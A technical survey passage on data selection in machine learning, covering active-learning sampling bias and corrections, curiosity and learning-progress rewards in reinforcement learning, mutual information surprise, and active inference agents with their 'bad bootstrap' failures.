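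Dasgupta and Hsu propose a different remedy. Their learner sorts the unlabeled items into a tree of clusters, labels random items within each cluster, and splits clusters whose labels turn out to be mixed. It samples more from the more mixed clusters. They note that this can backfire when one cluster has 5 percent minority labels, which a split could separate from the majority, and another is an even mix that no split can improve. The learner sends ten times as many queries to the second cluster, so random sampling would do better. This is the same problem as with the red and blue objects. However, they prove that their method never ends up much worse than the best available clustering.

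### The ratio between test and training data

A learner cannot calculate the three terms, since it doesn't know *f*\*. Tang and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit on the error that shows what the choice of data can influence. The limit has the form

error ≤ *C* × (*B*² + sampling error − *k*Â)

*B* is the largest gap anywhere between the best version of the model and the truth. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to the number of labels. Â is like the last term of the decomposition, but averaged over the training data. *k* is a constant of about 2.

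*C* is the density ratio, the largest value of a case's frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. When the share of circles among the red objects fell from 20 to 2 percent, the ratio for circles was 10. For a group that the learner never samples, the ratio is infinite and the limit is uninformative. Because *C* multiplies *B*², an unrepresentative sample makes a given amount of misspecification more harmful, as earlier work had already established. If the model is correct, *B* is zero, and more labels can compensate for an uneven sample as long as every kind of case has some chance of selection.

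Errors that point the same way increase the error in the decomposition, but Â has a minus sign in front of it because it concerns the places where the learner takes measurements. If both errors are in the same direction at some point, a label there will pull the model back toward the truth, so it is a good place to measure.

### A rule that also asks for representative data

Tang and colleagues turn this analysis into an acquisition rule called R-IDeA, for "representative, informative and de-amplifying." It multiplies three scores:

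R-IDeA(ξ) = EIG(ξ) × (1 − λ*M*₁/*M*₀) × *D*(ξ)

*M*₀ measures how much the inputs selected so far differ from those the model will face in use, and *M*₁ is the same quantity after adding ξ. When the weight λ is near 0, the second score has almost no effect. When λ is 1, any candidate that makes the sample less representative gets a negative score. Unlike expected information gain, the rule therefore needs a description of future inputs, though not their labels.

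To compute *D*, the learner trains a rival predictor that fits the existing labels but disagrees with the current model. *D* is high where their predictions differ by more than a chosen distance τ. The rival stands in for *f̄*, and the aim is to find places where the two errors are in the same direction.

The argument for *D* has a gap. Tang and colleagues present a proof that a large enough distance between the current model and *f̄* guarantees such a place, but the distance does not show whether the two models' errors have the same sign. If the truth at some point is 0, the best version of the model gives 1, and the current model gives −9, then the distance is 10 but the errors have opposite signs. The case for R-IDeA therefore rests on its experimental results.

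They compared it with random sampling, expected information gain alone, and R-I, which leaves out *D*. The curve-fitting experiment used *y* = 1 + 2*x* − 0.5*x*² and a version with an added cubic term. In the sound experiment, the learner had to locate two sources from the loudness at chosen points. In the drug experiment, it chose when to take blood samples over 24 hours.

| | Curve | Sound sources | Drug concentration |
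|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| What the model gets wrong | Assumes a straight line | Strength of the sources and the background | Assumes two absorption pathways instead of one |
| Lowest error in the main comparison | R-IDeA | R-IDeA | R-IDeA |
| A setting where R-IDeA did worse than random sampling | λ = 0.25, with the cubic term | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |

In the curve experiment, expected information gain alone had a higher error than random sampling at both levels of misspecification. R-IDeA had a lower error than random sampling, but its advantage shrank when the cubic term made the model more wrong. When the model was correct, all the methods ended with about the same error.

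Representativeness cannot be the whole explanation for these results, because in the sound and drug experiments R-IDeA chose the least representative data of any method and still had the lowest error. De-amplification, the explanation Tang and colleagues give, cannot account for the curve experiment, where the model is a straight line and the cross term on the test cases is zero. The benefit there must come from a smaller estimation bias. *D* may help by sending the learner to places where two models that both fit the data disagree.

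The last row of the table shows the main practical difficulty. A value of λ that worked well in the drug experiment was harmful in the sound experiment, and the best τ also varied. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of these settings to future work. Comparing settings would require labeling a random sample of cases, which active learning is meant to avoid.

### Should the learner correct for its own choices?

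Instead of choosing different data, a learner could keep its acquisition rule and adjust for it afterward, though there is a respectable argument that no adjustment is needed. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) reports that MacKay noted the bias from selective sampling but dismissed it because of the likelihood principle, which holds that data affect a conclusion only through their probability under each hypothesis.

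By Bayes' rule, the probability of a setting θ after some experiments is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of each outcome under θ. The learner chooses each experiment based on earlier data, not on which θ is true. Given those data, the probability of choosing that experiment is the same for every setting, so it cancels out.

The algebra is correct for any model, but its usefulness depends on one of the model's parameter settings being true. If the true relationship is *y* = β*x*², a learner that assumes this form and measures only at *x* = 1 finds the true β without correction. If the learner assumes *y* = β*x* instead, no value of β is true. Bayes' rule then favors whichever line fits best at the points measured, so the choice of points determines the answer. Farquhar and colleagues make the same objection and add that the likelihood principle is controversial.

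The usual correction is importance weighting, which, like the correction for patrol records, gives more weight to cases that the learner was unlikely to choose. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights for the common case where a learner picks from a fixed pool without repeating items. If the learner will label ten items out of 1,000, the first item it picks gets a weight of about 0.11 if that item had ten times the average chance of being picked, and about 9.9 if it had a tenth of the average chance. The weights approach 1 as the learner labels more of the pool.

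For any fixed model, these weights make the average error on the chosen data an unbiased estimate of the average error over the population, provided every item has some chance of selection. A learner that always picks the item nearest its cut, like the one that overlooked the second group, has no labels from that group to reweight. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking items at random some of the time, or turning the scores into selection probabilities.

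In linear regression, training with the weights improved predictions. The other test used a neural network with about 80,000 parameters, which learned to classify images of handwritten digits or clothing from a few dozen labels. There the weights removed the bias as intended and often reduced random variation, but the network's predictions were about the same or slightly worse.

Two opposing biases explain the results. A flexible network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so its error on them is lower than its error on new cases. Active learning selects unusually hard examples, which raises the training error. The linear model overfit little, so removing the selection bias helped. On the digits, the two biases were similar in size and canceled out, so removing one left the other uncorrected. On the clothing images, overfitting was the larger problem, so the correction made little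 difference.

*Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* shows that querying uncertain cases also moves a classifier toward fewer wrong labels overall, whereas standard training minimizes a smoother measure of error. This difference may explain why a classifier trained on a selected subset sometimes does better than one trained on all the data. However, the result can vary with the starting point, as it does in Dasgupta and Hsu's example on a line.

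The two arguments against correction therefore depend on different assumptions. MacKay's requires the true process to be among the hypotheses. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues use a model flexible enough to fit nearly any set of labels, in which each label mostly affects predictions for similar cases. Neither argument covers a simple model that omits part of the true process, which is where correction helps most. Their network was also small by current standards, and its acquisition rule gave every image some chance of selection, so the results do not show that a large model does not need labels from a group it never samples.

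Changing the model sometimes works better than changing the weights. Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, studied systems that monitor structures such as bridges and request an inspection when its expected value exceeds its cost. Their original classifier modeled what the sensor data look like in each state of damage. Because it requested inspections selectively, its model of those states became distorted, and maintenance decisions got worse late in the learning process. Classifiers that model only the probability of each state given the sensor data were much less affected, and could also reduce the number of inspections. They also tried learning from the uninspected data, which worked only when the assumed shape of the data was suitable.

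The case for weighting is stronger when measuring a finished model, because there is no further training and no overfitting to cancel. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it for that purpose even with neural networks. With weighting, a team could choose which test cases to label and still get an unbiased estimate of the error, if it recorded the probability of each choice.

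## Curiosity driven by prediction error

The learners in the previous section could run any experiment on their list, but a robot exploring a building has to reach a room before it can observe anything there. Its designers may therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that bring more reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. When the task rarely gives reward, designers can add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes itself. A common kind is curiosity, a reward for reaching observations that the agent predicts badly.

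*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) shows the benefit of a curiosity reward in a nine-room maze. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal in the last room did not find it in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

### One error, two directions

A curious agent has two parts that learn. One is its policy. The other is a predictor *f*, which takes the current observation *x*ₜ and action *a*ₜ and predicts what comes next. The prediction error is

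*e* = ‖*f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − φ(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ turns a raw observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called features. In the simplest case, it leaves the observation unchanged. The error *e* is the shared signal, which one part is trained to reduce and the other to increase.

| | Predictor | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | Predictions | Choice of actions |
| Aim | Make *e* small | Make *e* large |
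| Role in the loop | Update rule | Acquisition rule |

The conflict is useful as long as training can reduce the error. The agent goes where its predictions are poor. As the predictions improve, the reward there falls, and the agent moves on.

Burda and colleagues trained agents with no reward except curiosity on 54 tasks, mostly video games. In 75 percent of the Atari games, one version of the agent scored higher than random play. The agents avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator. But in some games curiosity did worse than random play. The good results may also partly reflect how people design games, since they reward good play with something new.

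### The noisy television

If an outcome is random, even a perfect predictor will keep making errors. The warehouse learner's signal eventually fell even for blue objects, because the learner divided the variance by the number of observations. An agent rewarded with the error itself would keep testing blue objects forever.

The standard illustration is a television that shows unpredictable images. Burda and colleagues put one in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although agents sometimes learned to reach the goal if training ran long enough. They point out that this can happen even if the world isn't random, because a predictor that is too simple, or an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, will also have errors that never go away. Such an agent may keep collecting data that contain a distinction its predictor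 doesn't represent, even though the predictor cannot use those data.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Agents moved around a grid of 900 squares, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid the patterns were fixed, and in the other half every visit produced a new random pattern. The agent rewarded for prediction error moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. After 35,000 steps, its average error on the fixed patterns was 7.11, slightly worse than the 7.07 it would have scored by guessing "halfway between black and white" for every pixel. An agent that moved at random had an average error of 2.35.

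### What the features leave out

One remedy is to choose features that discard the noise. A popular method, inverse dynamics, trains a network to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Encoding whatever the action changed helps the network do this, but encoding leaves moving in the wind does not. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that an agent using these features will get no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states.

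However, features also partition observations. Swapping one observation for another with the same features changes neither the prediction error nor the reward. Suppose a door opens at noon whatever the agent does. The door doesn't help to identify the agent's action, so the features can omit it. The agent then gets no more reward for seeing the door open than for seeing it closed, even if the door leads to half the building.

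Burda and colleagues call features "sufficient" if they keep all the important information, and they rate inverse dynamics features only as "maybe" sufficient. Raw pixels keep everything, but agents using them did badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details made up most of the prediction error. A designer therefore has to discard some information, often before anyone knows what matters.

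Exploration that relies on features learned by predicting actions can fail even without randomness. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) constructs a case with two states that never follow from the same previous state. A network that predicts the action from the previous and current states doesn't need to tell these two apart, so its features may merge them. An exploration algorithm that uses those features then fails to find a way to reach each one.

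Merging is sometimes harmless. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines groups for which any policy that maximizes the chance of reaching the group also maximizes the chance of reaching each member. An agent can explore such a group as a unit without loss, although it may still need to tell the members apart to predict what happens next. The red objects in the warehouse are not such a group, because a learner can order many of them and hardly ever receive a circle.

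Rewards based on counts have the same weakness. A typical bonus is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to a cell. If a learner counts objects by color alone and has tested 99 red squares, its first red circle is the hundredth red object and earns 0.1. The circle would earn 1 if the count included shape. *#Exploration* (2016) assigned each game screen a short binary code and counted visits per code. 16-bit codes gave only 65,536 cells, too few to separate meaningfully different screens, and performance suffered. With longer codes, more screens look new, and the bonuses may overwhelm the game's own rewards.

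Features learned through inverse dynamics also fail to exclude noise that the agent can trigger. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) gives the example of an agent with a remote control. A change of channel reveals that the agent pressed the button, so encoding the screen helps predict the agent's action. Hou, An and Du (2025) measured the effect in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, using a simulation of a car on a hill. Agents using these features normally covered 91 percent of the combinations of position and speed, but only 13 percent when one action could freeze the car and replace its readings with random numbers.

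### Rewarding progress instead of error

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the prediction-error reward in 1990, also proposed an early alternative. As Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recounts, the first version "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. In 1991 Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the improvement itself. In its simplest form,

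progress = *e* before the update − *e* after the update

with both errors measured on the same observation. A screen of white noise earns almost nothing over time, because the predictor never gets better at predicting it. A dark room soon earns nothing either, because the predictor has no error left to remove. The reward is largest where the predictor is currently learning fastest.

This solves the noisy television problem in principle, but it does not help when the model fails to represent a distinction. Once the warehouse learner's average for red objects has settled, its progress on them is zero, just as it is for blue objects. Schmidhuber intended the agent to lose interest in data that seem likely to remain unpredictable, whether because of noise or the predictor's own limits. Bhaskara and Wang likewise consider it an advantage that their reward ignores errors their model cannot reduce.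 That is sensible if nobody is going to change the model, but it means that low progress is not evidence that the model's partition is adequate. Measuring progress on a held-out audit would at least cover cases that the agent has stopped visiting.

*Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) describes a variant that measures progress separately within each region of similar situations, so an agent can't earn a reward just by moving from a hard place to an easy one. The result depends on how situations are grouped into regions.

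Progress is also hard to measure, because one step's improvement is a small difference between two noisy numbers. On the grid of pixel patterns, an agent rewarded for one-step progress finished with an error of 2.94, compared with 7.11 for an agent rewarded for error and 2.35 for one that moved at random. Random movement works well there because no walls block the way. Bhaskara and Wang used a second network to estimate how much error will remain at each place after training, and rewarded their agent with the current error minus this estimate. That agent finished with an error of 1.86. The second network came within 5 percent of the true noise level after only 400 steps, since learning how hard something is to predict can be easier than learning to predict it.

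Hou and colleagues instead compare the current error with an estimate of the error the previous version of the predictor would have made. In the car task with noise, their agent had the best coverage of any method, at 67 percent. Without noise, its coverage was 76.5 percent, lower than four of the six alternatives, so a designer who expects little noise may prefer another method.

### The alarm and the display

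A reward might fail because training is difficult, or because even an agent that maximized it perfectly would explore badly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) isolated the second possibility in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by working out mathematically which behavior maximizes each reward.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays off. If it plays, the display responds to its button presses with digits and random colors, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

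Inspecting is the better way to explore because an agent that knows the rule can use it, with some random numbers, to generate the kind of record that playing would have produced. An agent that only played cannot work out the rule from its record, since after any finite silence the alarm might still ring later or might never ring. In the worst case, its answer about whether the alarm will ever ring is no better than a coin flip.

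| Reward | What earns it | Choice that maximizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based | Observations that have been rare so far | Play, if the agent adds up rewards over at least 64 steps |
| Surprise | Observations with a low predicted probability | Play |
| Empowerment | Influence of actions on a later observation | Play |
| Information gain | Learning which possible world is the real one | Inspect |
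| Brier | Squared changes in the probabilities of those worlds | Inspect |

(The last four results hold for any fixed rate of discounting, where later rewards count for less than earlier ones.)

Surprise is the clearest case of a bonus that rewards known randomness. Each color on the display is a fair coin flip, so it yields one bit of surprise every time, even though the agent knew the rule from the start. The count-based bonus shrinks as observations repeat, but playing produces more variety than a blank display, so it still earns a larger total bonus. Empowerment fails because it rewards the ability to change the digit on the display, which the agent gives up by inspecting. The agent's description of the machine is correct, so none of these failures comes from a misspecified model.

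Information gain is the same quantity that guided the choice of experiments in the previous section. Other measures of how much beliefs change can rank options in the wrong order. Suppose one option reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals only three of them, one at a time. If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possible combinations, the first option gets 1.875 and the second gets 1 at each step, or 3 in all, so the option that reveals less scores higher. Information gain ranks them correctly, at 4 bits and 3 bits.

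Viteri and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any strictly better explorer has higher total information gain and total Brier reward when there is no discounting. The main conditions are that there are finitely many possible worlds and that the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability. If every world has a probability of at least *a* and the average error is ε, the error in any single world is at most ε/*a*. The alarm could ring after any of infinitely many delays, so no positive *a* works for all of them, although the proof does extend to some infinite sets of worlds. Over an endless run without discounting, information gain in the alarm example totals two bits whether or not the agent inspects.

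Learning progress does not have the same guarantee. In another example, one button reveals an unknown fact about the world and the other gives a coin flip, and either answer then repeats forever. The buttons produce records that look alike, so a data compressor with no information about which button is which scores them alike. Viteri and colleagues prove that in at least one of the two possible assignments of the buttons, an agent can earn the maximum total progress by pressing the uninformative one.

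In practice, the hardest condition to check is that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the real one. MacKay's criteria for choosing data also assumed this. Viteri and colleagues leave open how to validate such lists. They also construct a score that rewards better exploration for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it.

### Mutual Information Surprise

Researchers can also use a surprise signal to check whether learning is still going well. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mutual Information Surprise* that the two usual measures are poor at this. Shannon surprise, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), is high when an output *y* was unlikely given the input *x*, so it is high for every throw at a dartboard where darts land completely at random, even though the model learns nothing from them. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation shifts the model's beliefs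 about its own parameters. It is near zero for these throws once the model is settled, but it tends to shrink as data accumulate, so it may be small even for a strange and important observation.

Their alternative looks at a batch of *m* new observations after *n* old ones:

MIS = *Î*ₙ₊ₘ − *Î*ₙ

*Î* is an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Wang and colleagues derive a range that MIS should stay within if the true mutual information is constant. A value below the range suggests that learning has stalled or gone backward, and a value above it suggests a sudden gain.

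They tested this on a simple rule in which the output is the last digit of the input. The first 100 inputs were between 0 and 30.

| What came next | MIS |
|---|---|
| Inputs from 30 to 100, same rule | Within the range |
| The input 7, a hundred times | Below |
| New inputs with random digits as outputs | Below |
| Only inputs far from all earlier ones | Above |
| The correct rule, after 100 random outputs | Above |
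| A new region with new output values | Above |

All six results were as expected. The single-observation versions of Shannon and Bayesian surprise mostly fluctuated erratically, and the running totals mostly drifted in one direction, with no clear point at which to act. But the scenarios closely follow the causes of high and low MIS that Wang and colleagues had already listed, so they are more of a demonstration than an independent test.

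The other test was a simulated pollution map that changed over time, with ten new measurements per time step. Rules based on MIS reduced the error of four existing sampling methods by 24 to 76 percent. Without the rules, the methods did worse even with 25 measurements per step. MIS is also a shared signal, because the rules use it to decide both how widely to sample and when to split the data between two rival models and drop one.

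It also depends on which variables the learner records. Suppose the warehouse learner records only color, and half of its objects are red. When circles fall from 20 to 2 percent of the red objects, the mutual information between color and outcome rises from 0.07 to 0.26 bits, because red has become a better predictor of an outcome of 1. With enough data, MIS would go above its range. Wang and colleagues interpret this kind of rise, where outputs become more predictable from inputs, as a reduction in noise and generally a good sign, but here it would mean that circles had mostly stopped arriving.

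## One objective for perceiving and acting

In a curious agent, one part learns to lower the prediction error and another learns to raise it. Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, instead gives perception, learning and action the same aim of minimizing a quantity called free energy. Engineers also use it to build learning programs. It is the most explicit defense of using a single objective both to revise a model and to choose its data, and some of its advocates have given one of the clearest accounts of how such a loop goes wrong.

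### Free energy, present and expected

An active inference agent has a model *P*, which assigns a probability to every combination of observations *o* and hidden quantities *x*. The hidden quantities include the current state of the world and the model's own parameters. The agent's beliefs about them are a second probability distribution, *Q*. Variational free energy is

*F* = KL[*Q*(*x*) ‖ *P*(*x* | *o*)] − log *P*(*o*)

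The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match, so the first term is the gap between the agent's beliefs and those Bayes' rule would give it. The second term is surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability.

The commuter thinks it equally likely that the bus is late on 20 percent or on 80 percent of wet mornings. One wet morning it is late. This had a 50 percent chance under the model, so the surprise is 1 bit. If the commuter's beliefs stay at 50–50, the first term adds 0.32 bits. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher rate to 80 percent, and adopting that figure reduces *F* to 1 bit. Changing beliefs cannot reduce it further. To do better, the commuter would have to act so that later observations are probable under the model.

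Goals enter the theory this way. Designers write them into the model as probabilities, so an agent meant to keep its temperature at 37°C has a model in which 37°C is the likely reading. The agent then compares plans by their expected free energy. For a plan π, this is approximately

*G*(π) = −E[log *P*(*o*)] − E[KL[*Q*(*x* | *o*, π) ‖ *Q*(*x* | π)]]

In this formula, *P*(*o*) is high for preferred observations. The first, goal-seeking term is low when the plan is expected to lead to those observations. The second, information-seeking term is the expected information gain from the design of experiments, which measures how far the agent expects the observations to move its beliefs. It has a minus sign because the agent minimizes *G*. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that removing the goal-seeking term leaves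 ordinary Bayesian experimental design.

The objective measures an action's value for the goal and the information it yields in the same units, so the agent can trade one against the other. When no action does much for the goal, the agent chooses the one that yields the most information.

### A simulated bacterium

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, tested the two parts separately. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by "running" forward when a chemical gets stronger ahead and "tumbling" to a random new direction when it gets weaker. The simulated bacterium senses only whether the chemical gradient ahead is positive or negative, then runs or tumbles. Its model gives positive gradients a high probability, which makes them its goal. It starts with random beliefs about how each action changes the gradient and must learn the real effects.

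The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. They then placed each bacterium 400 units from the source and let it act for 1,000 steps without learning. All four types chose actions by expected free energy in this test, so any difference came from the models they had learned. In a separate test, after 4,000 learning steps, the researchers counted the bacteria that failed to get at least 50 units closer to the source.

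| Basis for choosing actions while learning | Performance in the test | Accuracy of the model | Failures after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and information | Best, after the least learning | Intermediate | 0% |
| Goal only | Little better than with no learning | Lowest | 36% |
| Information only | Good, but needed more learning | Highest | 0% |
| Random | Good, but needed more learning | Highest | 0% |

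The bacterium learned as much from random actions as from information-seeking ones because there were so few situations to learn about. In a larger simulated world, information-seeking actions produced considerably more accurate models than random ones.

The goal-only bacteria had the least accurate models, yet they made the smallest errors when predicting the results of actions they chose themselves. Ranking the four models by their errors during normal operation would therefore have put the least accurate one first. The information-seeking bacteria made the largest errors because they kept choosing actions whose results they could not yet predict.

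### Bad bootstraps

Tschantz and colleagues call the goal-only failure a "bad bootstrap." An agent's early model is poor because it rests on little data, and the actions the agent selects with it produce more data of the same kind, which entrenches the model. In one failed case, the bacterium tumbled constantly, even when it was already facing the source, because its model wrongly implied that tumbling was more likely than running to give a positive gradient. Since it never ran, it never collected the data that would have corrected the error. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps made no difference.

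To illustrate the size of the obstacle, suppose the model predicts a positive gradient after 50 percent of runs and 60 percent of tumbles, and its preferences give positive gradients a probability of 90 percent. The goal-seeking part of *G* then favors tumbling by 0.32 bits. More tumbling makes the estimate for tumbles more precise but doesn't change the estimate for runs.

The information-seeking part can break this cycle. Tschantz and colleagues took a failed model and let the bacterium continue learning with both parts. It tumbled for about 900 steps, and the information it expected from tumbling gradually fell. The information it expected from running stayed the same because it had no new data about running, so eventually the two parts together favored a run. The bacterium learned from its first runs that running toward the source usually keeps the gradient positive, and from then on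 the goal-seeking part favored running too.

Escaping a bad bootstrap this way depends on the balance between the goal-seeking and information-seeking parts. If the preference for positive gradients in the example were 99 percent instead of 90, tumbling would have an advantage of 0.66 bits, and running would need to provide twice as much information to overcome it. Tschantz and colleagues set the balance by hand, multiplying the goal-seeking part by one-tenth. The purely information-seeking and random bacteria also escaped every bad bootstrap, so the reason to combine the two parts is that learning then takes less data.

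### When a less accurate model works better

The bacteria that did best had less accurate models than those that acted at random. Tschantz and colleagues consider this a benefit, because an agent with limited resources should learn what its goals require and ignore the rest. The successful bacteria learned a lot about running up the gradient and much less about everything else. The researchers could also remove more parameters from these bacteria's models than from any others without loss.

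This argument bears on objective mismatch, a known problem in reinforcement learning. Many programs train a model to predict accurately and separately train a policy to earn reward with the model's help, and these two objectives can conflict. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route that needs 10 minutes or one that needs 11. One model predicts 20 and 21 minutes, and another predicts 10.6 and 10.4. Training for accuracy favors the second model because its predictions are much closer, but it would lead the robot to take the slower route. A policy can also learn to choose actions whose results the model predicts too favorably. If one objective governs both the model and the actions, improving the model should not reduce performance on the task.

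In active inference, an agent's model becomes accurate in the situations that matter for its goal, partly because its preferences steer it toward those situations and it collects data there. Tschantz and colleagues accept that a more complete model might be better when the goal changes.

They also measured accuracy narrowly, comparing each learned model with one that had the same variables and structure but unlimited data, so a missing variable would not count as an error. The model of the bacterium omits the bacterium's position and orientation and the location of the source. It works well without them, but the researchers chose that simplification knowing the task. The experiment does not test whether an agent would notice that its model lacked something it needed.

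### Known unknowns only

The false belief in the bad bootstrap was about the effect of running, which the model already had a parameter for. That made it a "known unknown", the term Tschantz and colleagues use for what the information-seeking part of the objective can find. The model has no parameter for a distinction it doesn't represent, so no observation can be expected to reduce uncertainty about that distinction.

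The warehouse learner, which records color but not shape, shows the difference. After a fairly large number *n* of tests of either red or blue, one more test of that color provides about 0.72/*n* bits of information about that color's average. After 72 tests of each color, another test of either provides only about 0.01 bits, and the learner still lumps red squares and red circles together.

Advocates can reply that free energy itself should reveal the problem. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) argues that if a model is wrong in some meaningful way, the agent cannot reduce free energy to a satisfactory level and should look for a better model. But the agent would have to know what level is satisfactory. For red objects, the learner's average surprise settles at 0.72 bits. Like the variance, it would be the same if shape made no difference, and it would drop to 0.14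 bits if circles fell to 2 percent of the red objects.

The first theoretical guarantee for agents that minimize expected free energy has a similar limit. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, give the information-seeking part a weight β and prove that, if β is large enough, the agent's beliefs converge on the truth. The expected probability left on wrong hypotheses falls to ε or below within

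*T* = β*H*₀ ÷ (*A*ε) steps

*H*₀ is the agent's initial uncertainty, *A* measures how well the observations separate the true hypothesis from the others, and β is the largest weight used. The weight may need to rise as the expected information gets smaller. The proof assumes that the agent's initial list of hypotheses includes the true one. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent could also use the concentration of its beliefs to decide when to stop. This would be risky with a misspecified model, since the learner that fitted a straight line to a curve also ended up with very little uncertainty about the slope.

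An agent can seek information about its model's structure as well as its parameters. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), an agent chooses the observations that best distinguish between candidate models. Suppose the learner in the warehouse gave equal probability to "only color matters" and "shape decides the outcome for red objects." The expected information gain would then be 0.61 bits from testing a red circle and 0.11 bits from testing a red square, so the learner would test the circle first.

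This works because someone has already included shape in the list. In the simulations by Friston and colleagues, the agent already knows how a puzzle with three colored balls works and has a set of possible rules for what counts as a correct answer. They call this a partial solution. Other learners can add new components to their models, but *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still treats learning a model's structure as ongoing work.

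### Where the information-seeking part comes from

Active inference would have a stronger claim to a single objective if seeking information followed from minimizing free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it does not. Two of them also worked on the bacterium study. They carried variational free energy forward to future observations and obtained a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future:

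FEF(π) = −E[log *P*(*o* | *x*)] + E[KL[*Q*(*x* | *o*, π) ‖ *Q*(*x* | π)]]

The last term is the expected information gain again, now with a plus sign. An agent that minimizes FEF is therefore penalized for gaining information, because ordinary free energy penalizes moving beliefs away from where they started, which guards against overfitting. Subtracting the information gain from FEF gives expected free energy, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information-seeking part is present "by construction."

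They describe FEF as discouraging exploration, though the other term can offset the penalty. Suppose the commuter does not mind whether the bus is late, and knows that it is late on half of dry mornings. The two terms are 0.72 and 0.28 bits for a wet morning, and 1 and 0 bits for a dry one. Each pair adds up to 1 bit, so FEF gives no reason to prefer either morning. Expected free energy is 0.72 bits for the wet morning and 1 bit for the dry one, which favors the wet morning. Whether FEF discourages exploration or is neutral about it, the incentive to explore comes from subtracting the second term.

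Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative to expected free energy that measures the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it wants. This alternative contains the same information-seeking part, and they do not object to using expected free energy.

In the main reply, De Vries and colleagues prove that minimizing variational free energy does produce planning by expected free energy, along with a penalty for complexity, if the model includes added terms called epistemic priors. One favors plans that keep many future states open, another favors states with predictable observations, and a third favors observations that are informative about the parameters. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) notes that these priors are functions of the agent's current beliefs, whereas a prior normally does not depend on the beliefs that inference produces.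 The proof shows that a single minimization can handle both perceiving and acting, but it moves the added terms from the objective into the model without explaining why an agent should have them.

Expected free energy also has more than one definition. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues find that one definition yields all four formulas in common use but has no rigorous justification, while another has a justification but yields only two of them. The first also limits the preferences an agent can have if it needs them for both states and observations. For example, if a sensor with two readings matches the true state 60 percent of the time, no preference about states corresponds to wanting one reading 80 percent of the time. Champion and colleagues stress that working agents exist under either definition, but results for one do not automatically apply to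 the other.

### An information term that stopped exploration

The choice of formula can determine whether an agent explores at all. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues built two neural-network agents to move simple shapes around an image. The agents differed only in whether they used the information-seeking term of expected free energy. The agent that maximized reward alone solved the task, while the one that minimized expected free energy chose "down" almost every time and failed.

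One network in these agents predicted the next hidden state, and another inferred that state once the image arrived. Information gain should be high when the prediction and the inference differ, because the image has then changed the agent's beliefs. In the formula that Champion and colleagues tested, the information-gain term instead favored actions that kept them close. An agent that repeats one action becomes very good at predicting its result, which keeps the difference small. The action "down" also had an average reward of zero, while every other action had a negative average.

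Training and action both reduced the same difference here, and the easiest way to reduce it was to stop trying anything new. In a curious agent, training and action work against each other, so a shared objective can remove a useful conflict. However, an earlier deep active inference agent did solve the task. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* also gives a form of information gain that avoids this behavior and is computed entirely from the agent's forecasts.

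Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, have since shown that the information-seeking part can work with neural networks. Their agent learned four control problems from scratch, with no useful reward signal until it got near the goal. The table gives the average share of the tenth episode that each agent spent in the goal region, over ten runs. The baseline is PETS, a planner that uses several neural networks, with an exploration bonus tuned separately for each problem.

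| Problem | With information-seeking | Without it | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Raise a two-part pendulum | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
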